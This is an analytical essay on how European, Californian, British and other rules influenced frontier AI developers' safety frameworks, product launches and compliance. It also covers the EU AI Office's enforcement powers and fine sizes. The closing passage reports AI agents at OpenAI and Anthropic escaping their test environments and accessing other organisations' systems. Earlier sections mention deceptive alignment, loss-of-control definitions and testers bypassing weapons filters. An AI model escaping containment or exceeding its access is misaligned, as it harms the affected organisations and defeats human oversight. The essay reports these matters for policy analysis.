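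Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to the new laws by writing a new framework alongside its existing safety policy. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a framework for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements", while the older Responsible Scaling Policy remained the company's voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and added a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU.

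The material that appears only in a company's compliance document is a fair estimate of what the law added to its paperwork. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds harmful manipulation as a risk category, gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes, and commits the company to consider every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. The exceptions to that last commitment cite an appendix of the Code by number.

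OpenAI borrowed the Code's language on evaluations but loosened the commitment. Samwald and colleagues wrote that signatories "will continuously" assess risk through lighter tests at chosen trigger points, while OpenAI wrote that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests at such points. OpenAI was already moving in this direction before the Code was final. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a growing set of automated tests that April, because the company was improving its models more often and needed to test them faster.

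The public documents fall furthest short of the Code on outside testing. The Code normally requires independent evaluators for a model that is riskier than its predecessors, but OpenAI's compliance framework says only that the company "may" seek their input. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, criticises Google for promising to involve outsiders only "as needed", without explaining when that would be or what they would see. Anthropic went further in its voluntary policy, which provides for outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The AI Office receives fuller versions of these documents than the public does, so the companies may have promised it more.

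Incident reporting changed more clearly. OpenAI's compliance framework describes how staff detect a possible safety incident, investigate it, and decide whether the law requires a report and by what deadline. Both the EU and California impose reporting deadlines, so either's rules could have caused the change.

Comparing system cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, reveals less. By April 2025, OpenAI had already published safety findings for six systems, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. The Code mainly adds a longer report for the AI Office, and Christoph expected compliance teams to start preparing the first ones in spring 2026. Because these reports are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether their tests differ from those in the system cards.

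### A test for attributing a change to the EU

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether European rules caused a change:

- **Timing.** The company made the change after it could have known about the European duty. Drafts of the Code were public from November 2024, so a change in early 2025 can still count.
- **Reference.** The company names the Code or the AI Act as a reason.
- **Wording.** The company uses phrases that are distinctive to the Code, rather than terms the whole industry shares.
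- **Other causes.** No other law, customer, incident or research finding explains the change equally well.

Whether developers changed how they test and train models matters most and is the hardest to establish. A reference to the Code in a compliance document is weak evidence that the Code changed a company's practices, because the company wrote the document to satisfy regulators. If an American company doesn't mention the Code, that is also weak evidence that the Code had no effect, because the American government has attacked European digital rules, which gives the company a reason not to credit them.

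Comparing wording is a surprisingly good way to tell European influence from Californian influence. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, labels its clauses by whether they derive from the Code, SB 53 or neither. The same method works on OpenAI's compliance framework, which defines cyber risk almost word for word as the Code does. Its definition of loss of control begins with the Code's phrase about being unable to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" and ends with SB 53's list of crimes, from murder to theft. The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage also comes from SB 53.

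Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) never mentions the Code, but some of its wording is very close to the Code's. It promises a review every year, or sooner if there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it has been "materially undermined". The Code has the same trigger in nearly the same words, and it also divides the review into adequacy and adherence. California requires a yearly review too, but the trigger for an earlier one comes from the Code. The framework also mentions "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", an awkward phrase that OpenAI uses too and that is a heading in the Code's security appendix.

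The same version of Google's framework raises its recommended security for models with dangerous abilities, to guard against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, both of which the Code names. Another cause is plausible, since the GovAI commentary notes that people increasingly see insiders as a serious threat to AI companies. Google may also settle for less than the recommended level if its security matches that of rivals with similar models. The Code probably influenced how Google describes its security, but the framework cannot show whether Google's engineers protect anything differently.

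Google's decision in September 2025 to extend safety reviews to large internal uses of a model is evidence against European influence. The AI Act does not clearly cover models that a company never releases, whereas California's bill did, and Governor Newsom signed it a week after Google's decision. Google may also have acted on its own concerns about models that speed up AI research.

The Code had the most room to change practices at companies that lagged behind their rivals, and xAI is the best candidate for such an effect. xAI promised a finished safety framework at the 2024 Seoul summit but missed its own deadline. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, signed the Code's safety chapter at the end of that month, and published both a system card and the finished framework in August. The timing suggests that European pressure may have helped to end the delay, but criticism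 from other developers and the scandal over Grok's antisemitic posts that July could have done so alone.

Meta refused to sign the Code but still updated its framework as the deadlines approached. The AI Act and Californian law both bind Meta regardless, so European rules may still have influenced the update. Signing the Code is therefore a poor guide to which companies will put their practices in writing.

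### Harmful manipulation

Manipulation is the best risk for trying the whole test, because developers disagreed about it before the Code was final and California's law does not count it as a catastrophic risk. The Code defines manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. For example, a model might hold long private conversations with millions of voters and adapt its arguments to each one.

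Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to obey while pursuing other aims (Google DeepMind, 2025). On 22 September, the company added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, which is a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

The timing is consistent with European influence. Google made the change ten weeks after the EU published the final Code and seven weeks after the duties began. Earlier drafts had already listed manipulation as a systemic risk.

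Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition built on the company's own research into how AI manipulates people. They credited experts in industry, academia and government in general terms and did not mention the EU.

Google's wording only partly matches the Code's. Google used the Code's name for the risk, "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI had called persuasion. But it wrote its own definition, which covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. That definition omits the Code's references to large populations and personalised targeting.

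No American law required Google to add manipulation as a risk, and no obvious incident prompted it. Google was not following the industry either, since OpenAI had removed the same risk five months earlier. The only other serious explanation is Google's own research, because the company had studied manipulation before the Code existed and might have added the category anyway. The Code most likely affected when Google added the risk and the name it chose, while the research made the addition possible.

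Google changed its testing as well as its documents. It told Axios that it had developed new evaluations, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (March 2026) published a study that randomly assigned people to one of several conditions, all but one with an AI model, and measured their attitudes before and after. Google linked the study to its new capability level. Seven months after adding that level, the company still called it exploratory and expected that it might change substantially.

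OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from 2023, made persuasion one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy (OpenAI). The company removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, when it began requiring tracked risks to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

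Thirteen months later, OpenAI restored manipulation as a risk category in its compliance framework, which lists the Code as one of its legal bases. The test is much more conclusive here than it is for Google. OpenAI had considered the risk, decided not to include it in its own policy, and then listed it again only in the document it wrote for regulators. California did not ask for the category, so the EU almost certainly prompted OpenAI to restore it.

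It led to little publicly visible change beyond that. OpenAI sets out three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. The company calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. Its definition of manipulation is also narrower than the Code's. It concentrates on coordinated campaigns, such as election interference, which monitoring can detect more easily than persuasive private conversations.

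OpenAI's argument has some merit. A laboratory test can show that a model changes people's minds about a policy, but persuasion is often legitimate, and the harm may depend on who uses the model and how many people they use it on. But a company can only monitor what passes through its own systems, and by then the model is already in use. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four of its named risks, so OpenAI's public framework appears to fall short. The AI Office could press OpenAI to add the missing tiers, unless the confidential version already includes them.

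Anthropic has treated manipulation similarly. Its December 2025 announcement listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control among the subjects of its compliance framework, but not manipulation. By 23 July 2026, ten days before the AI Office gained its powers, Anthropic said the framework also covered manipulation. Either the company had added it or the first description was incomplete. The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy still did not include manipulation, which again suggests that the company tracks it because a regulator asks for it. Anthropic has given no separate reason for tracking it.

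### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

The strongest evidence against European leverage is that Anthropic weakened a safety commitment after the Code took effect. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development and deployment of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. No other promise by a leading developer restricted training as much. On 24 February 2026, less than seven months after the EU's duties began, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise.

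Anthropic blamed competition. One of its executives told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The company also mentioned a lack of effective regulation in a statement that Firstpost quoted.

That second reason is awkward for the EU, because the Code already bound Anthropic to develop or release a model only if the company judged the risks acceptable. Anthropic may have meant that no rule bound all its competitors equally, or that nobody was enforcing the rules yet. Either way, the Code did not assure Anthropic that its rivals would stop at the same point. The Code also did not prevent the change, because it lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A company can therefore drop a fixed promise to pause and still comply.

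Keeping its voluntary safety policy separate from its compliance framework may have made it easier for Anthropic to drop its best-known commitment. In December 2025 the company had argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their safety practices. Two months later it openly abandoned that commitment, which was in the policy it had by then classed as voluntary. Nothing suggests that Anthropic separated the documents for this purpose, but the separation means that regulators hold it to the compliance framework while it can freely revise the voluntary policy. It had issued three more versions by the end of May, according to its own list.

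Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added a public roadmap for safety work, risk reports published every three to six months, and outside review of those reports. These make Anthropic's decisions easier to examine, but they replaced a limit on what the company could build.

Anthropic's rivals had already made their safeguards depend on what others do. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm the danger and announce the change. Google DeepMind considers whether competing models have weaker safeguards when it judges how much risk its own model adds. A developer that expects to lose customers by being careful will be careful only if its competitors must be too. A binding rule could solve this, but the EU's rule covers only companies that sell in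 Europe and leaves the hardest judgement to each company.

### Training and alignment

No developer has documented a training or alignment method that it changed because of a European or Californian rule. The compliance documents mention training mostly as one option among several. Google lists alignment training alongside monitoring and limits on what a model can access. OpenAI's section on safety measures covers monitoring, automated filters, expert advice and a promise not to release a model whose remaining risk is too high.

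The methods that companies do describe have other origins. Anthropic trains its models using a written constitution that sets out the values and behaviour it wants from them. It traces this approach to research it published in 2022, before the EU had agreed on any duties for general-purpose models. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it said the Code advanced principles the company had long championed, which suggests that it did not expect the Code to change its methods.

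The Code could have changed developers' practices without the public knowing. A developer might have retrained a model after a test it ran for the AI Office and described this only in a confidential report. It could also have removed dangerous material from its training data partly to satisfy the Code and given scientific reasons in public. But companies publish a good deal about alignment, and a signatory would gain favour in Brussels by crediting the Code for an improvement. Their silence is modest evidence that the Code has led to few improvements.

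Convincing evidence would show, with dates, that a developer ran a test it had not run before the Code, found a problem, and changed how it trained the model as a result, even though it could have used a filter. Google's work on manipulation is the closest public example, but it has so far reached only the testing stage.

### Influence through testing in Britain

The United Kingdom has tried to influence developers without a law like the AI Act. Its AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests leading models and tells the developers what it finds. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that such institutes have an unusual advantage because they combine technical expertise with the standing of a government body. Developers give these institutes access voluntarily. Anthropic names the British institute, its American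 counterpart and METR among the organisations that have tested its models.

Some of this testing led to changes that the developers acknowledged. In September 2025 Anthropic described how British and American government testers had found ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with weapons. One finding led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing a single weakness. OpenAI said the same month that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on its protections against biological misuse. In response, OpenAI changed product settings and retrained some of its filters.

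This is better evidence of causation than anything in the European record. The developers named the institute, described the problem it found and said what they did about it. No law or customer demand explains the repairs equally well. But companies choose which findings to publicise, and they like to be seen cooperating with governments. American officials also took part in the work, so Britain does not deserve all the credit. The changes affected the safeguards around the models, and there is no sign that either company changed how it trained them.

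Britain has little leverage over a developer that does not cooperate. Google told Time that it gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March 2025. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety-testing promise it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and the government had no power to penalise it. A developer can also accept the findings that are easy to act on and ignore the rest.

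The AI Office has the opposite problem. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, but it has fewer people who know how to examine one. On the day the EU published the Code, its chairs urged the Commission to copy the British institute's recruitment methods, which included head-hunters, trips to California and much higher pay than usual. Their statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, which had 38 a year later.

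For now, Britain has a stronger record of getting safeguards changed than the EU, although the EU has stronger powers. A lagging bloc could combine skilled testers with the power to require testing. Developers would have a reason to welcome testers who find problems before criminals do, and could not refuse them when the findings were likely to be expensive.

### Standards that developers propose themselves

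Developers also propose standards, both to lawmakers and to each other. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it also called for a federal law. The law would require large developers to publish a safety framework and a system card for each model, and would prohibit them from lying about following the framework or punishing employees who reported violations. The company wanted the standards to stay flexible and not prescribe particular technical methods. It said responsible developers already follow such practices, so the law would mainly bind the others.

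In its framework, Google DeepMind recommends a minimum level of security for the whole industry at each level of dangerous ability. The strictest applies to a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. Anyone who stole such a model and had enough computing power might soon build far more capable ones. Google recommends exceptional security for such a model even if this slows innovation, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. Google thinks the protection would otherwise do little good, presumably because a thief could steal an equally capable model from a less careful rival.

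If all the leading developers accepted a standard like this, none would fall behind a less careful competitor, the worry that led Anthropic to end its pledge. The operators who signed the GSM memorandum also made their commitment jointly, but they gained a larger market by keeping it. An AI developer could save money by secretly breaking the standard, so somebody would have to check that developers were following it.

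The EU could do that without having written the standard. Because the Code ties best practice to what leading developers accept, the AI Office could argue that signatories had to meet a level of security that most of them had endorsed, and could use its powers to check whether they did.

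## Refusals, delayed launches and withheld models

Publishing a safety document costs a developer little, so it is weak evidence of how much the developer values European customers. Decisions about where to sell are better evidence, because a company that keeps a product out of Europe loses sales there. In the cost model, a developer stays in the bloc when its earnings there exceed the cost of the cheapest way to comply. Staying therefore shows only that the market is worth more to the developer than that cost, which may be low.

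### Signing, half-signing and refusing the Code

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories. Accexible, which was still listed in April, was among those missing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all remained. Few of the other signatories train models powerful enough to fall under the safety chapter.

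Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that already tested its models could get these benefits with little extra work.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety, but it called the copyright provisions overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation. The one developer that picked between chapters therefore accepted the safety commitments and objected to the rest.

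Meta refused the whole Code on 18 July 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), Joel Kaplan wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Code does go further than the Act in some respects. For example, the Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models but does not expressly require them to bring in independent evaluators before release, as the Code normally does. By September 2026 Meta had still not signed.

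Refusing the Code does not remove the legal duties, which have applied to every new general-purpose model since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta has to make its own case that its methods are good enough. Models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

Meta gave up one way of proving that it complies with the Act, but it kept its European customers. It may have thought it could comply more cheaply in its own way, or doubted that the law would be strictly enforced. Either way, its refusal is weak evidence that European safety duties cost more than the market is worth.

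The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list. They have less to lose in Europe than the American companies, and people can download and run many of their models without buying anything from them. After Italy's privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but downloaded copies of the model kept working.

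### Italy suspends ChatGPT

The same regulator, the Garante, had tried the threat of exclusion on OpenAI, a much larger company, two years earlier. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. At the end of the month the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, set out the conditions for lifting the order. By 30 April OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and let people object to that use, including people who had never used ChatGPT. Its legal basis for training on users' data had to be consent or "legitimate interest", not the need to fulfil its contract with them. It also had to ask users' ages and correct false statements about people, or erase the statements if correction was technically impossible. It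 had until September to introduce a system to verify ages.

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. The changes reached different distances:

- The age check applied to users in Italy, according to Lewis Silkin (2023), a law firm.
- A new form let users across the EU object to the use of their data for training, Cyprus Mail (2023) reported.
- OpenAI gave more information to Europeans and "in some cases, also non-European users", in the Garante's words, as quoted in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

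On 25 April, three days before the service returned, OpenAI had also given ChatGPT users worldwide a switch that kept their conversations out of training. Italy probably affected the timing, and the worldwide release looks like a de facto Brussels effect, since the Garante had no power to demand the switch for Americans. But customers also gave OpenAI a reason to offer it everywhere. Companies were worried that employees might paste secrets into ChatGPT, and OpenAI was preparing a business version with stronger data controls.

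The Garante's order changed the notices and controls around ChatGPT and the data OpenAI could use in future, but it did not require OpenAI to retrain the existing model. Making a language model stop repeating a false claim about someone is hard, and the Garante had allowed for this by accepting erasure instead of correction. Lewis Silkin notes that OpenAI told people to request deletion.

OpenAI gave way quickly, partly because the changes were cheap and partly because it risked losing more than the Italian market. Regulators in Spain, France, Poland and several German states also opened inquiries, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

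In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The fine was suspended for a year before a Rome court annulled it in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the court annulled it because Italy lacked the authority to judge the company, not because it found OpenAI innocent. By then OpenAI had been operating for three years with the changes it made in 2023. The fine achieved less than the immediate loss of the Italian market, which had led OpenAI to make those changes within four weeks.

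### Products that arrived late, or not at all

Companies have since held back many AI products in Europe themselves. These are the best-known cases, together with the two Italian orders and three restrictions from 2026 that affected users well beyond Europe:

| Product | What happened | Law or reason given | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Offline in Italy from 31 March 2023 | Privacy, by the regulator's order | Restored 28 April 2023 |
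| Bard (Google) | Left the EU out of a launch in 180 countries in May 2023 | Privacy, after questions from the Irish regulator | Launched July 2023 |
| Meta AI assistant | European launch postponed in June 2024 | Privacy | Text-only version launched March 2025 |
| Llama models that handle images (Meta) | Withheld from the EU, announced July 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly privacy | Licence of April 2025 still excluded EU companies |
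| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | Left the EU out in September 2024 | None named | Launched October 2024 |
| Apple Intelligence | Missing from EU iPhones in October 2024 | Competition | Launched 31 March 2025 |
| Sora video generator (OpenAI) | Left the EU out in December 2024 | None named | Launched February 2025 |
| DeepSeek app | Blocked in Italy from January 2025 | Privacy, by the regulator's order | Ban still in place in March 2026 |
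| Live translation on AirPods (Apple) | Left the EU out in September 2025 | Competition | Launched December 2025 |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Limited to chosen organisations from April 2026 | Risk of cyberattacks | EU agency received Mythos 5 in September 2026 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Disabled worldwide on 12 June 2026 | American export order | Fable 5 returned 1 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Limited to vetted partners in June 2026 | American government's request | EU agency later received a cybersecurity version |

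Nobody blamed the AI Act's safety duties in any of these cases. Five concerned privacy, and two concerned the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms open some of their features to rivals. The three cases about dangerous capabilities all date from 2026, and the restriction did not come from a European rule in any of them.

Eight of the 12 cases began before the duties on general-purpose models applied, which weakens this evidence. OpenAI also gave no legal reason for two of its delays. Some commentators suspected that the AI Act's ban on recognising emotions had delayed the voice mode, but that ban covers only workplaces and schools and did not start until February 2025. Sora was also late in Britain and Switzerland, where the AI Act does not apply. Both countries have privacy laws similar to the EU's, so privacy law is a likelier cause, though a shortage of computing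 capacity would also explain a staggered launch.

Meta's decision to withhold a Llama model from the EU is the most drastic of the voluntary ones, but it is weak evidence of how much the European market is worth. Meta gave the model's weights away, so it lost almost no direct revenue by leaving Europeans out, and even a small legal risk could outweigh that revenue. The company told Axios in July 2024 that its problem was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not the AI Act. It still planned to release the model in Britain, whose privacy law is nearly the same. That suggests Meta was more worried about how EU regulators would apply the law than about its wording.

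Apple kept selling iPhones in Europe without the disputed features. Holding back one feature shows only that a company will give up what that feature would earn in Europe during the delay, which is far less than the whole market is worth. Apple also had a reason to make the delay visible, because it was campaigning against the Digital Markets Act and missing features might turn customers against the law. Most of the voluntary delays ended within six months, which is consistent with a company that wants European sales but is in no hurry to comply.

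Privacy law did affect how companies used data for training. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts after talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, by the time Meta resumed in May 2025 it had made its notices clearer, made it easier to object, and added steps to remove identifying details and filter the model's output. The same regulator took the social network X to court, and in September 2024 X agreed to stop using EU users' posts to train Grok.

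These changes affect development more deeply than anything the Code has visibly achieved. They also show how a developer can avoid early forking. It can leave European posts out of its training data and still train a single model for the whole world, so a rule about data need not require a second training run. Rules about how a model must behave offer no similar way to avoid forking, unless a filter is enough to comply.

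### The model Europe could not get

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release to the public. It gave access to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Reporters contacted eight European national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AI Security Institute published its own test results within about a week of the announcement.

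GGI, a network of professional firms, points out that European guidance recommends staged access and user vetting to reduce systemic risk. Anthropic's restriction was therefore consistent with the Code, but there is no sign that the Code caused it, since Anthropic cited the danger of cyberattacks. The restriction was also awkward for the EU, because a developer that meets its safety duties by withholding a model from most customers may also withhold it from European authorities.

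It was unclear whether the AI Act gave Brussels a right to see Mythos. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the Act, said the EU was left out because Anthropic had not put the model on the EU market. But the Commission's guidelines also treat internal use as putting a model on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there, so the Commission could have argued that the Act applied. Even so, it could not compel anyone to comply until August.

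Anthropic declined to attend a European Parliament hearing in early May, citing short notice. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that OpenAI took advantage by offering the Commission access to a model with abilities similar to those of Mythos. The offer came in a letter that month from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with governments. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office had its powers, the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

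Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May. A few days later Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, though the two sides were still negotiating the conditions. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* (2026) attributes the agreement to pressure from finance ministers and the European Central Bank, which had learned that the model was finding flaws in software that European banks use.

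On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and the more widely available Fable 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reports that some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview version, but ENISA had no access.

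Washington lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious use, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also added filters to block the technique that had caused the alarm. The home government obtained new promises and a technical change in under three weeks by threatening the company's sales everywhere.

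ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that ENISA waited five months for Mythos after it was first announced, but got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after that model's release. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, the newest version.

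The Commission confirmed ENISA's access five weeks after the AI Office's powers began on 2 August, but this timing is weak evidence that the AI Act secured it. Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before the powers began, and the American order explains part of the delay that followed. The prospect of the powers may have helped persuade Anthropic in May. OpenAI's offer probably helped too, because it raised the risk that a rival would become Europe's partner in cybersecurity. The Commission has not said which of these mattered.

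ENISA also wanted Mythos partly as a tool for defending European networks. The Act gives the Commission access to a model to evaluate its risks and check whether the developer is following the law, but it doesn't clearly require a developer to let another agency use its best product for that agency's own purposes.

### Does needing a product weaken the buyer?

A bloc can credibly threaten to shut out a product only if it would lose less by going without the product than by letting it in unregulated. Italy could make that threat in 2023 because ChatGPT was four months old, few businesses relied on it, and a month without it did Italians little harm. Blocking DeepSeek's app was just as easy because Italians had plenty of other chatbots.

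By 2026 European banks and governments wanted to know which of their systems Mythos could break into, so a ban would have hurt them more than Anthropic. The June shutdown made this dependence obvious. Some European politicians called it a "kill switch", and Fortune (2026) reported that governments had begun to see reliance on American technology as a strategic weakness. These cases support the claim that a bloc has less power over a company when it needs the company's product than when it merely buys it.

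Mythos is an imperfect test of the claim, however, because Anthropic was hardly selling the model in Europe. The EU would have had few sales to threaten even if it had not needed the model. Britain needed it as much as the EU did but got it months earlier. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff who could find faults that Anthropic wanted to know about, so both sides gained. What a government can offer a developer seems to matter at least as much as how badly it needs the product.

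Competition between suppliers also makes a bloc's need for frontier models less damaging. Once OpenAI had offered a similar model, the EU could have managed without Anthropic's. BNP Paribas, a French bank, and Mistral AI began work on a European alternative during the standoff. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 can. But a second American supplier would not have helped in June if Washington had extended its order to both companies, and Washington had already asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

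In July the Commission published an action plan that aims for regular, secure access to advanced models and better skills for evaluating them. Skilled evaluators would give the EU something to offer, as Britain has, and would be useful even for models that never go on sale in Europe.

### China's rules and absent American developers

China has more than three times as many people as the EU and has regulated AI services more directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow rules on training data and content, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers must also label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

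These rules have little influence on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because none of them offers its leading models to the public in China. OpenAI blocked Chinese developers' access to its API in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. China can block a foreign service that breaks its rules, but that doesn't threaten a company that already refuses Chinese customers. In the cost model, such a developer earns nothing from the bloc, so it has no reason to comply even with a rule that costs little to follow.

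China's generative AI rules did not drive these companies out. OpenAI left China off its list of supported countries when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months before the rules took effect. China's internet censorship, American security policy and fear of helping a rival state all gave the developers reasons to stay away. American developers label some AI-generated content, but OpenAI began adding hidden labels to its images in February 2024, a year and a half before China required them.

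Apple is in a different position because it sells iPhones in China. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in phones sold there. Apple had changed its product for China before, when it removed Wi-Fi from its Chinese iPhones. Chinese rules could influence which supplier Apple chose in China without giving OpenAI, whose model Apple used elsewhere, any reason to change that model.

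China's rules affect how Chinese models behave abroad. Downloaded copies of DeepSeek's R1 model repeat official positions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, even when they run on American computers. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity responded by training its own version of R1 to answer questions on those subjects. This is a documented change to training prompted by the effects of a foreign government's rules, but Perplexity made it to reverse those effects.

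## Enforcement in Europe and pressure from the United States

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to compel developers to cooperate. It soon faced a hard case involving AI agents that had escaped their developers' test environments. By then the US government had been threatening for nearly 18 months to retaliate against European digital rules.

### What the AI Office can do

The Office can start by requesting information from a developer, and it can seek a fine if the answer is incomplete or misleading. If documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so.

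The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for evaluators to have access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can match or exceed what the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise a developer could see the tests and prepare its next model for them, much as some manufacturers made Wi-Fi equipment that recognised only the three signals in Europe's first radar test.

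After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or can restrict or withdraw the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is both initial evidence that the developer has broken the law and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

A fine takes longer because the Commission first opens proceedings, sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. Such commitments might change the developer's practices more than a fine would, because they could specify how it must contain or test its models.

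### How large a fine would be

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any developer with a turnover above €500 million. In December 2026 Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. At that rate the maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion. The limit for a fine in 2027 would probably be lower, because the law uses turnover from the previous financial year and OpenAI's revenue grew during 2026.

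OpenAI's sales in the EU are not public. Siegmann and Anderljung's estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market gives a plausible middle figure:

| EU share of revenue | EU sales per year | Maximum fine as a share of EU sales | Time off the EU market that would cost as much in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.5 billion | 60% | 31 weeks |
| 15% | $7.5 billion | 20% | 10 weeks |
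| 25% | $12.5 billion | 12% | 6 weeks |

A single fine would therefore cost OpenAI much less than leaving Europe for good. But on the middle estimate, an order that kept its models off the market for a whole summer would cost it more in lost sales than the largest possible fine. The Commission's strongest threat is to block sales, although doing so would also cut off European customers.

### The first test

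In summer 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agent accessed systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's accessed systems at three organisations.

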